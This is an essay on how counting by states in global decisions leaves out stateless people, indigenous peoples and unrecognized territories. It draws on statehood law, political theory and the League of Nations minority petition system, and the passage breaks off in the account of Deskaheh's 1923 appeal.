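# Stateless people, indigenous peoples and unrecognized polities when global weight runs through states

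## How people drop out when states carry the weight

Under state-based weighting, people's views or interests count in collective decisions only through a recognized state. Either every state has equal weight, as in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, where China and Tuvalu have one vote each, or a state's weight grows with its population. Person-based weighting instead counts each human being once, whatever their nationality or lack of one.

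States wrote the rules of most global institutions, so most of those institutions count by state. This works badly for people without any nationality, indigenous peoples divided by borders or outnumbered by other citizens, emigrants who live in one country and hold another's passport, and people in self-governing territories that are not generally recognized as states. Anyone consulting "the world" about a treaty or the values an AI system should follow has to decide how to treat these groups.

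A voting scheme can combine equal votes for states with population weights. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member governments vote on EU law. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, about 80% of that law passes under a rule that requires the support of at least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures each January using data from the EU's statistical office, so a state that grows faster than other members gains weight, whether or not the additional people may vote there.

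Under either form, a government normally casts its whole weight for one side. If a country of 80 million splits 45 million to 35 million, its delegate still casts all 80 million for the larger side, so 35 million people add weight to a position they oppose. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, quote a warning that population weights would give the spokesmen of large nations "too much power in relation to the numbers of their sponsors". The warning concerns large countries, but the same mechanism leaves a permanent minority without a say in a country of any size.

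### Getting onto the list of states

The usual test of statehood comes from the International Conference of American States' *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, have ratified it, but lawyers elsewhere use it too. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 4, states are equal in law however much power they have, which is the idea behind one state, one vote.

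Recognition is a state's acceptance of another entity as a state. It is partial when some states accept the entity and others do not, as with Kosovo and Taiwan. Jurists have long disagreed about its legal effect. Under the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges a state that already exists in law. Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention adopts this position, and Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, finds considerable state practice to support it. For example, Arab governments that refuse to recognize Israel have still held it to humanitarian and human rights law, which would make little sense if Israel did not exist as a state in law.

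According to the constitutive theory, recognition creates a state. Hillgruber (1998) writes in *The Admission of New States to the International Community* that a new state is "not born, but chosen". His best case is Bosnia-Herzegovina, whose government controlled only a very small part of its territory when other governments recognized it. Recognition stood in for criteria that the country plainly did not meet. Hillgruber also points to Rhodesia, which had a population, a territory and an effective government. If these had been enough to make it a state, other governments' refusal to recognize it would not have affected its legal status, as they clearly intended.

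A defender of the declaratory theory can answer that the criteria for statehood have grown since 1933. Lawyers now also ask whether a new entity came about by unlawful force or in breach of self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and development. Crawford's objections to the constitutive theory are harder to answer. He asks how many states must recognize an entity before it exists, whether it exists only for those that do, and whether the others may invade it. Hillgruber replies to the last question that, for states that withhold recognition, the land still belongs to its former sovereign, so nobody may seize it. This protects the territory but assigns its inhabitants to the state they broke away from.

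The debate over whether statehood depends on recognition matters less to the distribution of weight than its prominence in textbooks suggests. Crawford, who rejects the constitutive theory that it does, concedes that there is little value in calling Taiwan or Somaliland a state if no one will engage with it as one. A territory can meet every criterion for statehood and still have no weight, because weight comes from having a seat, and existing members decide who gets one.

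UN members vote on admitting new states under Article 4 of the United Nations Charter. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948) finds five conditions in the article: a candidate must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, and be able and willing to carry them out. The judges held by nine votes to six that this list is complete, so a member may not openly demand anything further, such as the admission of other states at the same time. But they treated a member's actual reasons for its vote as "subject to no control", so a government can vote as it likes if it keeps its motives to itself.

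Admission to the United Nations takes two votes. A candidate first needs the support of nine of the fifteen members of the Security Council, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. It then needs two thirds of the General Assembly. The United Nations says it has no authority to recognize states, since only other states and governments can do that. But a single permanent member can keep a territory out of the Assembly for as long as it wishes. Crawford notes that the two Koreas waited some 43 years between independence and admission, and few people would argue that neither was a state in the meantime. The UN's specialized agencies keep membership lists that can differ from its own. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine in 2011. Anyone designing a weighting scheme therefore has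 to choose which list of states to use.

### People whom no state claims

The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, regards this definition as customary law, so it is relevant even to countries that have not joined the treaty. Who counts as stateless depends largely on how officials interpret the two halves of the phrase, and the UN refugee agency has issued a handbook on interpreting them (UNHCR, 2014).

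"The operation of its law" covers practice as well as written law. Suppose a country's law gives citizenship to everyone born there, but registrars routinely turn away one minority. Under UNHCR's guidance, the registrars' practice determines that the state does not consider members of that minority its nationals. If no other state considers them nationals either, they are stateless, and have been since they first met the definition, whether or not they have a certificate to prove it.

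The phrase "any State" in the definition of a stateless person raises the problem of recognition again. To decide whether an entity is a state, UNHCR applies the Montevideo criteria and the later additions to them, and requires neither UN membership nor wide recognition. It warns officials against simply adopting their own government's position on a disputed entity, because the decision would then reflect politics more than law. A person whose only real tie is to an entity that is not a state is stateless. Someone with a passport from an unrecognized territory can therefore be considered a national or stateless, depending on how others classify the territory.

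Statelessness is different from being a refugee, since most refugees have a nationality and most stateless people have never crossed a border. UNHCR's *Stateless people* puts the reported total at 4.5 million at the end of 2025, though UNHCR assumes the true total is much higher. The causes it lists include gaps in nationality laws, discrimination against minorities, new borders, and laws that stop women from passing on their nationality. Stateless parents have no nationality to give their children, so the condition can last for generations. Stateless people often cannot vote.

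Some people who meet the convention's definition are still not protected by it. The convention does not apply to people who currently receive help from UN agencies other than UNHCR (UNHCR, 1954). In practice, this mainly affects Palestinians helped by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

### Why "indigenous" has no official definition

Indigenous peoples are, roughly, peoples who identify as descendants of those who lived in a territory before colonization or before present state borders were drawn, and who keep distinct institutions. UN bodies have deliberately never adopted an official definition.

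The nearest thing to an agreed definition of indigenous peoples comes from José Martínez Cobo, a UN rapporteur whose study ran from 1972 to 1986. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *The Concept of Indigenous Peoples* (2004) reproduces his study's working definition. Under it, indigenous peoples have historical continuity with societies that existed before invasion or colonization, consider themselves distinct from the rest of society, are not dominant in it, and are determined to pass on their land and identity. An individual belongs by identifying as indigenous and being accepted by the group as a member. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989, has a similar passage, but it serves to define whom the treaty covers. The convention also covers "tribal" peoples, who may have lived in a region no longer than their neighbours, and makes self-identification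 a fundamental criterion.

During the drafting of a UN declaration on indigenous rights, representatives of indigenous organizations at a 1996 meeting categorically rejected any attempt by governments to define them. Governments called a universal definition neither desirable nor necessary. In 1997 the UN working group on the subject concluded that a global definition was not possible at that time and that the declaration did not need one. The General Assembly adopted the declaration without a definition in 2007. The UN had already adopted texts on the rights of "peoples" and "minorities", terms it has never defined.

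The indigenous side had good reason to resist a definition, because states would control any definition they adopted, and a people that failed to meet it could lose both its name and its claims. But governments can also exploit the lack of one. Barume (2025), writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the subject in *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples*, reports that several African governments maintain either that they have no indigenous peoples or that all their citizens are indigenous. Barume answers that indigenous peoples and their rights exist whether or not a state recognizes them. This argument applies the declaratory theory to peoples and has the same weakness, since a people may hold rights in law while the state that represents it abroad denies that it exists. In the consultations described in the United Nations' *Enhancing the participation of indigenous peoples’ representatives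 and institutions in meetings* (2020), some governments also cited the lack of a definition as a ground for reservations about a new status for indigenous representatives at the UN.

### Three ways of dropping out

A polity may have its own government, elections and statistics but be missing from the list of states, so the scheme leaves its people out. A stateless person may live in a recognized country and still be missing from every state's count, because officials count only nationals or because the person has no papers. Other people are counted, and so raise their state's weight, but cannot affect how their government uses it. Many indigenous peoples are in this position, including those whose members are all citizens and vote in every election.

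These exclusions need different remedies. A seat would help the excluded polity but not a minority inside it. A better census would include the people who are now uncounted, but on its own it would not give them a say.

A hypothetical case shows how large the effects can be. States A and B have 10 million people each. The border between them divides a people, P, with 2 million members included in each state's total. Another 1 million people live in B without any nationality, and B leaves them out of its figures. Territory T, with 5 million people, governs itself, but A claims it. The total population is 26 million.

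| What the scheme does with T | One state, one vote | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves T out | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% |
| Counts T as part of A | A 50%, B 50% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Gives T its own place | A, B and T one third each | A 40%, B 40%, T 20% |

Under population weights, A's share ranges from 40% to 60%, although no one has moved. In the middle row, A's government gains ten points from 5 million people who take no part in its elections and do not accept its rule, and it can then win any simple-majority vote alone. With equal votes, A gains nothing by counting these people, but it still has a reason to keep T off the list, since a seat for T would cut A's share from a half to a third.

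The 1 million stateless people are not in the table. If B counted residents instead of nationals, its population would rise to 11 million and, with T left out, its weight would rise from 50% to 52.4%. The stateless would still have no vote in B, so the whole gain would go to a government that does not consider them its nationals.

P has a different problem. Its members are citizens, and both states count all of them. But whenever P disagrees with the rest of the population in A and B, it loses by 8 million to 2 million in each state. Both governments then take the opposite position abroad, and the weight each carries includes P's members. If people were counted directly, P would make up 15.4% of the total, the people of T 19.2% and the stateless 3.8%.

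Suppose all of P, all of T and all the stateless support a proposal, as do 2 million of the remaining 8 million citizens in each state. In each state, 4 million of the 10 million citizens then support it, so both A and B vote no. If the scheme leaves T out, or counts it as part of A, the proposal fails with no votes in its favour. If T has its own place, the proposal still fails, by 80% to 20% when votes are weighted by population and by two votes to one when they are equal. Either way, it fails even though 14 million of the 26 million people, or 53.8%, support it.

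This result depends on each government casting its weight as a block. It would be much weaker if delegations split their votes in proportion to opinion at home. If people were counted individually, P would still lose on its own, since 4 million people would be outvoted by 22 million, just as 2 million are outvoted by 8 million. But its two halves could add their votes together across the border and look for allies in T.

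## Arguments for counting persons, peoples or states

Whether P's defeat in that example is unfair depends on what a global vote should count. Political theorists have argued for counting persons, peoples or states. Their answers differ in four cases: a stateless person, a people living in several states, a self-governing territory that few governments recognize, and an emigrant's grandchild who has inherited a nationality but never lived in the country.

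### Belonging somewhere

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who was stateless for more than a decade after fleeing Nazi Germany, writes about the millions of Europeans who lost their nationality between the world wars. The French and American revolutionaries had declared that the rights of man did not depend on any government, but Arendt observes that when people lost their own government, no authority remained to protect those rights. During the Second World War, stateless people fared worse than enemy aliens, whose governments still protected them indirectly through international agreements.

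Arendt concluded that people have a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to a community that judges them by their actions and opinions. Someone in an internment camp in a democracy might speak more freely than a citizen of a dictatorship, but Arendt called this "a fool's freedom" because nothing the internees thought made any difference.

It is less clear what would restore the lost right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to a nationality, but Seyla Benhabib, a political theorist at Yale, objects that it guarantees nobody naturalization or membership anywhere (Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, *Rights*). Arendt did not want a world state, and *A pluralist theory of citizenship* (Bauböck 2018) quotes her later warning that one would be "the end of all citizenship". Most of the refugees she described wanted rights as Poles, Jews or Germans, not as human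 beings. Her argument therefore supports bringing everyone into some political community more than it supports a worldwide head count, which could record a stateless person's opinion without obliging anyone to act on it.

### Peoples or persons as the parties

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) applies it to the world, with representatives of peoples choosing the principles without knowing the size of their territory or population. Rawls argues that they would insist on equality among peoples and reject any rule that lets one people's gains outweigh another's hardships. This equality does not always mean equal shares, since he expects larger peoples to contribute more to common organizations and receive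 more from them.

Rawls chose the word "peoples" because states traditionally claimed the powers to go to war for their own interests and to treat their populations as they liked, and he did not want to attribute those powers to peoples. A liberal people has a reasonably just government under its citizens' control, citizens united by "common sympathies", and a willingness to offer other peoples fair terms. Rawls also includes "decent" peoples, which are not liberal but respect human rights and consult their members.

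Every party in the international version of Rawls's thought experiment still has a government and a territory. In the domestic version, Rawls treats society as closed, meaning that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. A stateless person has no representative in either version. A people divided by borders may have common sympathies but no government to represent it. Rawls admits that conquest and migration have mixed most populations, and hopes that a just state can meet the cultural needs of its minorities.

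Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, philosophers who took up Rawls's earlier theory, reply that persons are the ultimate units of moral concern. They argue that if the veil hides a person's class because nobody deserves to be born rich or poor, it should hide nationality too. The parties would then represent all human beings as individuals. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, finds it plausible to let representatives of peoples choose the rules for relations between states, but argues that they would choose quite different rules from Rawls's once they took account of the global basic structure, roughly the worldwide institutions that shape people's prospects.

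Rawls answered the complaint that borders are arbitrary by arguing that they must be drawn somewhere, because land, like property, deteriorates unless a definite agent is responsible for it. This is a reasonable case for having borders, but it does not settle who should vote on matters that cross them. A government can look after a forest without being the only representative of the people who live there. The cosmopolitan reply that only persons matter morally does not settle this either, because one can accept it and still think that states should cast the votes as agents of those persons.

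### Being affected and having a stake

The all-affected principle, in the simple form given in Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. But who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. Goodin, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), avoids this circularity by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts that this means almost everybody would vote on everything in one global democracy. He argues that including a few unaffected people does no harm, because they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out.

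Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds this version as implausible as the one it replaces. He would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. For most states, even this narrower rule would include people well beyond their borders.

If people should have a vote because a decision affects them, those with more at stake should perhaps have more votes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, defend weighting votes in this way for each decision. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) defends one person, one vote on the ground that stakes roughly balance out when a body decides many different things. He concedes that this may fail for a special-purpose body such as a water board. Many international bodies deal with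 a single subject, so they resemble a water board more than a parliament. In a body on forests, equal votes would give a forest people no more influence than the same number of city dwellers. But weighting by stakes requires someone to measure them, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate theirs if asked.

Bauböck thinks theorists have used one principle to answer too many questions. On his account, people affected by a decision have a claim to have their interests represented when it is made. People under a government's jurisdiction have a claim to equal protection and to contest what it does. Citizenship, including the vote, belongs to stakeholders, whom he defines as those whose autonomy and well-being depend on a polity's collective self-government and flourishing. Their stake is in membership, so an interest in one particular decision is not enough. Bauböck also rejects a separate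 electorate for each global issue, because its members could vote on an agenda but not control what was on it.

### Rights that belong to groups

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, bases group rights on individual freedom and gives a people no weight of its own. He argues that people choose how to live from the options their culture offers, and that no state can be neutral about culture, since it must at least choose an official language. The state supports the majority's culture as a matter of course, while a national minority can lose its land or language through ordinary votes. Kymlicka therefore supports land rights, autonomy and reserved seats that protect a group from outsiders' decisions, but he opposes giving a group power to restrict its own members' basic liberties.

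James Anaya, a legal scholar and former UN Special Rapporteur on indigenous peoples, bases his argument on self-determination, which the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also affirms. He argues that human communities overlap, so a people can govern itself in some matters and take part in wider institutions in others. He rejects the view that the world is divided into separate territories, each with one people and one right to a state, and he treats secession as only an exceptional remedy.

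In other work, Buchanan argues that a group may secede unilaterally only as a remedy for serious wrongs, such as grave violations of human rights or unjust annexation. He also argues that other governments should recognize a new state only if it meets minimum standards of justice, chiefly the protection of basic rights. This would make recognition less of a political favour, but the governments that now grant or refuse it would presumably still judge whether a new state met those standards.

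### The four cases

The table shows what each approach would do if a global body adopted it. "Stake" refers to Bauböck's principle.

| | Each person once | Everyone affected | Stake in a polity | Peoples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless person | Has a vote | Has a vote | Has a claim to citizenship where settled | Counts only through a people |
| People across several states | Members vote, but others can outvote them | Same, unless votes follow stakes | Has a claim to autonomy within each state | Can have one place across borders |
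| Territory few recognize | Residents vote | Residents vote | Has a claim if it represents its citizens and respects rival claims | Has a place if others accept it as a people |
| Emigrant's grandchild | Has one vote, as a resident of the world | Has a vote | Usually has no claim in the grandparent's country | Depends on the group's rules |

Counting persons helps stateless people most, because they would be counted without needing any government's permission. Bauböck normally opposes naturalizing immigrants without their consent, but he thinks statelessness leaves people so vulnerable that it could justify automatic citizenship in the country where they have long lived. Citizenship would make them members of a community as well as including them in the count, which is closer to what Arendt had in mind.

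A divided people gains less. In the earlier example, P has 4 million of the world's 26 million people. If it votes as a block, it wins whenever more than 9 million of the other 22 million, or about 41%, agree with it. P therefore has considerable influence on questions that divide everyone else. But it repeatedly loses on questions that set it against nearly everyone else, such as a dam that would flood its valley and supply electricity to both states, and those may be the questions it cares about most.

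Bauböck considers this domination even when every citizen has an equal vote, because a government accountable to a much larger electorate then rules a permanent minority. He argues that a majority of all citizens in a federation could not legitimately abolish or merge the member territories without counting those territories' votes separately. A global body could similarly require P's separate consent on matters of P's self-government. Goodin's version of democracy also allows this, since he accepts supermajority rules to protect entrenched minorities.

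Bauböck's preference for territorial self-government is a complication for peoples without a compact territory. He prefers it because groups defined by descent or religion have less internal disagreement, and because people who share a territory have to work out their differences. Pellegrino objects that the connection between jurisdiction, territory and democracy is looser than Bauböck believes. If Pellegrino is right, P could have common institutions on both sides of the border without any change to either state's borders.

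A territory such as T has fewer problems under any approach that ignores recognition. Its residents count as persons, and a decision affects them whatever their legal status. Bauböck adds two conditions for its claim to self-government to be legitimate. It must represent an actual citizenry, or a potential one that has wanted self-government for some time and experienced the lack of it as oppression. Its claim must also be compatible with the legitimate claims of other polities. T could meet the first condition through its elections, but A would certainly dispute that T meets the second.

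The emigrant's grandchild is a test case for whether a principle can exclude anyone. Bauböck thinks a third generation born abroad generally has too weak a stake to inherit citizenship, unless the parents renewed the link by living in the country. Goodin's assumption that unaffected people vote at random is also weakest here, because family loyalties could push their votes in one direction, a problem he acknowledges for expatriates. Exile can strengthen the link. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, summarizes Ashwini Vasanthakumar's argument that exiles often have a continuing stake in how their home country fares and may legitimately have some influence there. This argument would be harder to make for a grandchild who grew up elsewhere by choice.

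### What can be said for states

Most global bodies count states, partly because states designed them and partly because a government can answer to its voters for what it agrees to abroad. Bauböck compares a polity without boundaries to a spontaneous crowd, which has no procedures for counting votes and nobody to complain to. This is a good argument for letting democratic governments speak for their own voters. It gives little support to counting autocracies, which have the same vote in the General Assembly, and it fails for people who are counted but have no say.

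States also have the courts, taxes and police to carry out what they promise. A worldwide vote to limit fishing would achieve little without coast guards. Rawls, following Kant, fears that a world government with such powers would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. But states could enforce rules that other bodies help to make. Goodin proposes a higher tier of elected government with authority only over matters that cross borders, leaving local matters where they are. The argument from capacity also favours territories that govern themselves effectively but that few states recognize. If T patrols its own waters, its cooperation matters more to a fishing agreement than A's signature on its behalf.

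The most persuasive practical argument for counting states is that they form a short and fairly stable list. Nearly everyone belongs to a state from birth, which, as Bauböck notes, limits statelessness and makes particular states responsible for particular people. Some entries on the list are disputed, but a body listing the world's peoples would face far more disputes and have no agreed definition for settling them.

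### Objections to giving peoples a place

Someone would have to speak for each people, and the loudest organization may not be the most representative. Bauböck admits that testing whether a claim is representative can be very difficult. A global body could ask for elections, or for a mandate from the people's own institutions, and could let members challenge a delegation. Demanding more than this from a people would be odd when governments that have never won a free election keep their seats.

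Governments also fear that a seat would be a first step towards secession. It might be if seats were reserved for peoples that behaved like states. But state-based weighting already rewards secession, because where each state has one vote, a country that splits in two doubles its votes, while a minority that stays inside gets none. A seat that does not require independence reduces this reward. Bauböck adds that a minority with sufficient autonomy and constitutional recognition can have a duty to respect the state's territorial integrity.

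Double counting is a more technical problem. Suppose the body gives T its own place, adds P as a fourth unit, and weights each unit by population. If A and B keep their 10 million each, the weights add up to 29 million although the units contain only 25 million people, because P's 4 million members count twice. Subtracting those members from A and B leaves 8 million each and gives P 16% of the total. The body could also hold two counts, one of states and one of peoples, and require a majority in both. Each person would then appear once in each count, much as citizens of a federation belong both to the whole and to a member territory, but either side could block a decision.

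Subtraction requires a register of who belongs to P. A register can fix identities that people would otherwise hold loosely or combine, and it can endanger a group by making it conspicuous. Arendt cites a report that President Woodrow Wilson supported religious and linguistic rights for minorities but feared that "national rights" would mark them as separate bodies and expose them to jealousy and attack. Voluntary registration, with a right to leave or change one's answer, would reduce the first risk but not remove the second, and members of a persecuted people may have good reason to stay off the list. Nationality also fixes identities, usually at birth and often for life, but it rarely singles out a minority from its neighbours in the same way.

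## The League of Nations minority treaties and their petitions

After the First World War, governments tried to protect minorities without registering their members or giving them a seat anywhere. The victors had redrawn the borders of Central and Eastern Europe, leaving many people citizens of a state they had not chosen. They made certain states promise rights to their minorities and put these promises under the guarantee of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Minorities could not vote or speak at the League and could only send it petitions, meaning complaints to an international body from people with no seat in it.

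### Who made promises, and to whom

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, did not mention minorities, so a state had obligations to them only if it had accepted them separately. The United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities under the League of Nations* (1947) lists seventeen states and self-governing territories that accepted such obligations. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece, which had gained independence or land, signed special treaties. The defeated Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary and Turkey accepted similar clauses in their peace treaties. Albania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Iraq and Finland (for the Åland Islands only) made declarations to the League. The Free City of Danzig and Germany also had obligations, but Germany's covered only its part of Upper Silesia, an industrial region it shared with Poland from 1922.

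Germany was the only great power among the seventeen. Czechowska (2024) points out in *Konwencja genewska z 1922 r. a niemieckie prześladowania antyżydowskie na Górnym Śląsku* that France and Italy had also gained territories with many minority inhabitants, but they promised nothing. The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, told Poland that the great powers had long attached such conditions when they recognized new or enlarged states. Minorities in western Europe and the peoples of the colonial empires therefore had no treaty to invoke.

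The Polish treaty of June 1919 served as the model for the others. To prevent statelessness, it required Poland to grant nationality to anyone born on its territory who did not acquire another nationality at birth. Romania made a similar promise to Jews living there who had no other nationality. The treaties required equal civil and political rights for all nationals. Minorities could use their own language in private, in the press and at public meetings, and could run schools and charities at their own expense. In districts where they formed a "considerable proportion" of the nationals, the state had to offer primary teaching in their language and give them a fair share of public money for education, religion and charity. A few groups obtained more, such as the Ruthenians in the east of Czechoslovakia, who were promised self-government.

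The minority treaties mostly protected the rights of citizens. Poland promised to protect the life and liberty of all its inhabitants, but the League's guarantee covered only members of racial, religious or linguistic minorities and excluded foreign residents. The League could, however, examine whether a state had wrongly refused someone its nationality. The treaties required no census or register of minority members. Governments sometimes disputed a person's claim to belong to a minority, but League officials seem to have accepted most such claims.

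### What happened to a petition

The League's Council was a small executive body on which the great powers had permanent seats. Under the treaties, any member of the Council could bring a breach to its attention. Doing so meant accusing another government, as the British statesman Arthur Balfour warned in 1920, and members were very reluctant to do it. The Council therefore created a petition procedure through its own resolutions. Stone (1932), in *Procedure Under the Minorities Treaties*, observes that the treaties did not mention this procedure.

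A report that the Council adopted in October 1920 settled the legal status of petitions. Minorities could send them, but only as information. A petition could not put a case before the Council, and the petitioner never became a party.

Petitions went first to the League's Secretariat, which checked whether they were "receivable". Under the conditions the Council set in 1923, a petition had to concern rights under the treaties, come from an identified and reliable source, avoid violent language and contain something that recent petitions had not. It also could not ask to separate the minority from its state, which excluded any people whose grievance was that it belonged to the wrong state. The accused government could also contest receivability. According to Hansard (1930), the record of the British Parliament, Lithuania successfully contested a petition from Ukrainians, and Yugoslavia successfully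 contested one from Macedonians.

The League's test for accepting petitions was easier in one respect than those of many human rights bodies today, because petitioners did not have to go through their own country's courts first. Scheu (2018), in *Role mateřských států v systému meziválečné ochrany národnostních menšin*, thinks this helps explain why the League accepted a fairly high share of petitions.

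The Secretariat then sent the petition to the accused government, which had three weeks to say whether it wished to comment and two months to do so. The petition and comments went to the members of the Council, three of whom examined the case as a Committee of Three. From 1925, the committee could not include the accused state, its neighbours or a kin state (one where the minority's own people were the majority). Germany objected that a French member was hardly neutral about France's ally Poland.

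The committees met in private and kept no minutes. They never let a petitioner speak to them or sent anyone to investigate. Lucien Wolf, who handled many petitions for a British Jewish organization, described the result in a letter published by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency shortly before the reforms of 1929. A committee relied on the petition and the government's reply. The government had read the petition, but the petitioner never saw the reply and so could not correct it. Wolf wrote that most petitioners never heard what had been done about their complaint.

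Some petitioners learned more through unofficial channels. Scheu reports that kin states passed them confidential news, and that Hungary's representative in Geneva warned his government in 1924 that petitioners must not reveal what they knew. A minority without a friendly government had fewer such sources. When Pablo de Azcárate of the Secretariat visited the Ruthenians to check progress on their promised autonomy, he travelled with a Czechoslovak official and refused to meet local minority organizations.

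A committee could drop a case, refer it to the Council or negotiate quietly with the government. It usually negotiated, considering both the law and political matters such as the minority's loyalty. If a case reached the Council, the proceedings became public, but the petitioner still could not take part. The accused state sat as a full member of the Council for the case and, since decisions had to be unanimous, could block any resolution against itself.

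Any Council member could get around this veto by taking a minority dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which did not need the accused state's consent. But minorities could not go to the court themselves. Only Germany ever brought such cases. All three concerned Germans in Poland, and the court gave judgment in one. It also gave five advisory opinions on minority questions at the Council's request.

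### The Madrid changes and the numbers

The Council revised the procedure at a meeting in Madrid in June 1929. The Secretariat now had to tell petitioners if it rejected their petition as non-receivable. Committees could have five members in exceptional cases and could meet between Council sessions. When a committee closed a case, it had to send its reasons in writing to the other Council members, and it was to consider publishing the result if the accused government agreed.

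Wolf's two main requests had been that petitioners should see governments' replies and that committees should report to the Council instead of closing cases on their own. The letters to Council members partly met the second request. The first was not met, because governments' comments still ordinarily went only to Council members.

The Madrid resolution also required annual statistics. Scheu gives historians' counts for the years before it. The UN history reprints the later official figures, and British ministers reported the first two years' figures to Parliament (Hansard, 1931, and a later Hansard answer).

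| Period | Received | Receivable |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to June 1929 | 455 | 149 |
| June 1929 to May 1930 | 57 | 31 |
| June 1930 to May 1931 | 204 | 73 |
| June 1929 to June 1939, in total | 585 | 338 |

Few of these petitions went beyond a committee. Of the 122 receivable petitions in 1932–36, excluding supplementary ones, 16 (about 13%) reached the Council's agenda (Hansard 1937). Another 17 were still under consideration. Of the 105 decided, about two thirds ended with a finding that no one had shown a breach. In the other 35 or so, petitioners received "some form of satisfaction". Most of this must have come from private negotiation, since so few cases reached the Council. It is hard to know what they received, because the committees did not hear from petitioners and seldom published results.

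Totals for the whole period are less reliable. Scheu repeats an estimate that only 16 of about 900 petitions between 1920 and 1940 reached the Council, but this cannot be right if 16 reached it in 1932–36 alone.

Germans sent the most petitions up to January 1931, 104 of 525, followed by Bulgarians with 65 and Ukrainians with 63, according to a count cited in *Poland's Strategy to Neutralize the German Minority's Petitions* (Chałupczak, 2012). The Ukrainians had no kin state in the League at the time, so minorities without one also used the procedure, even if they had less help.

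### Upper Silesia and the Bernheim petition

Petitioners in Upper Silesia had stronger rights. When Germany and Poland divided the region in 1922, they signed a fifteen-year convention of 606 articles that imposed the same minority obligations on both. People could complain to a local minorities office, then to the Swiss president of a joint commission, and then to the Council. They could also petition the Council directly. According to Hansard (1931), by April of that year the Council had decided 32 petitions from Upper Silesia and eight from everywhere else.

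The convention also barred officials from checking whether a person really belonged to a minority. Poland wanted to exclude children from German-language schools if they failed a test of German, but the world court advised in 1931 that Poland could not do so.

The best-known petition came from the region's Jews, who numbered about 20,000 and whom the convention's drafters had hardly thought about. In April 1933, Adolf Hitler's government began to remove Jews from the civil service and the professions throughout Germany, which plainly conflicted with the convention. Lawyers from a Jewish organization outlined a petition against the new laws before they had anyone to sign it. Franz Bernheim, whom a department store in the Silesian city of Gliwice had dismissed because he was Jewish, volunteered to sign it. Polish diplomats had been secretly promoting such a petition since April, though it is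 unclear whether their efforts led to this one.

The Council took up the petition in the month it arrived. Seán Lester, the Irish delegate who reported on minority questions, recommended that Germany reinstate people who had lost their jobs because they belonged to the minority. Hansard (1933) records that the German delegate replied that Bernheim had no right to petition or to raise such a general issue. He argued that Bernheim had lived in Upper Silesia only briefly and was complaining about laws that mostly did not affect him. The Council referred the objection to three jurists, who rejected it, and then adopted Lester's report. Germany said that any violations were mistakes by junior officials and would be corrected (Hansard (1933)).

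The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report of the decision, *Jews Score Complete Victory over Germany as League Council Adopts Lester Report*, was too optimistic. Czechowska finds that for more than a year afterward, Jews in Upper Silesia still suffered like those elsewhere in Germany. But in August 1934 Germany declared that its laws against "non-Aryans" did not apply in the region, and it later suspended the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 there too. Harassment and complaints to the minorities office continued, but Jews there kept legal rights that other German Jews had lost.

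This protection applied only in Upper Silesia. Poland's delegate, Edward Raczyński, conceded that the Council had no formal authority elsewhere and called for a minimum of rights for every human being, but his call had no effect. Jews outside the region also sent petitions, but the convention allowed complaints only from states and members of the local minority. When the convention expired in July 1937, Jewish organizations hoped that Poland would seek an extension or a replacement. Instead, Germany and Poland issued matching declarations in November that covered only Poles in Germany and Germans in Poland.

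### Deskaheh in Geneva

Canada had made no promises about minorities, so the petition procedure was closed to indigenous peoples there. The Haudenosaunee (the Iroquois or Six Nations) did not see themselves as a Canadian minority in any case. Their council on the Grand River in Ontario held that they were allies of the British Crown and had never been its subjects. In 1920, Canada gave itself the power to remove individuals' legal status as Indians without their consent. It later dropped this measure, but its police raided the territory in December 1922. The council's speaker, Levi General, a Cayuga chief who held the hereditary title Deskaheh, then decided to go to the League.

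He relied on Article 17 of the Covenant, which covered disputes between a League member and a state outside the League. In *The Redman's Appeal for Justice*, which he signed for the Six Nations of the Iroquois in August 1923, he asked for recognition of their right to home rule, for compensation, and for an account of the trust funds that Canada held for them. He cited treaties with the Dutch, the French and the British. He quoted a memorial that Britain had submitted in 1912 in an arbitration with the United States, which said that the Dutch and then the English had recognized the Six Nations as independent nations and allies.

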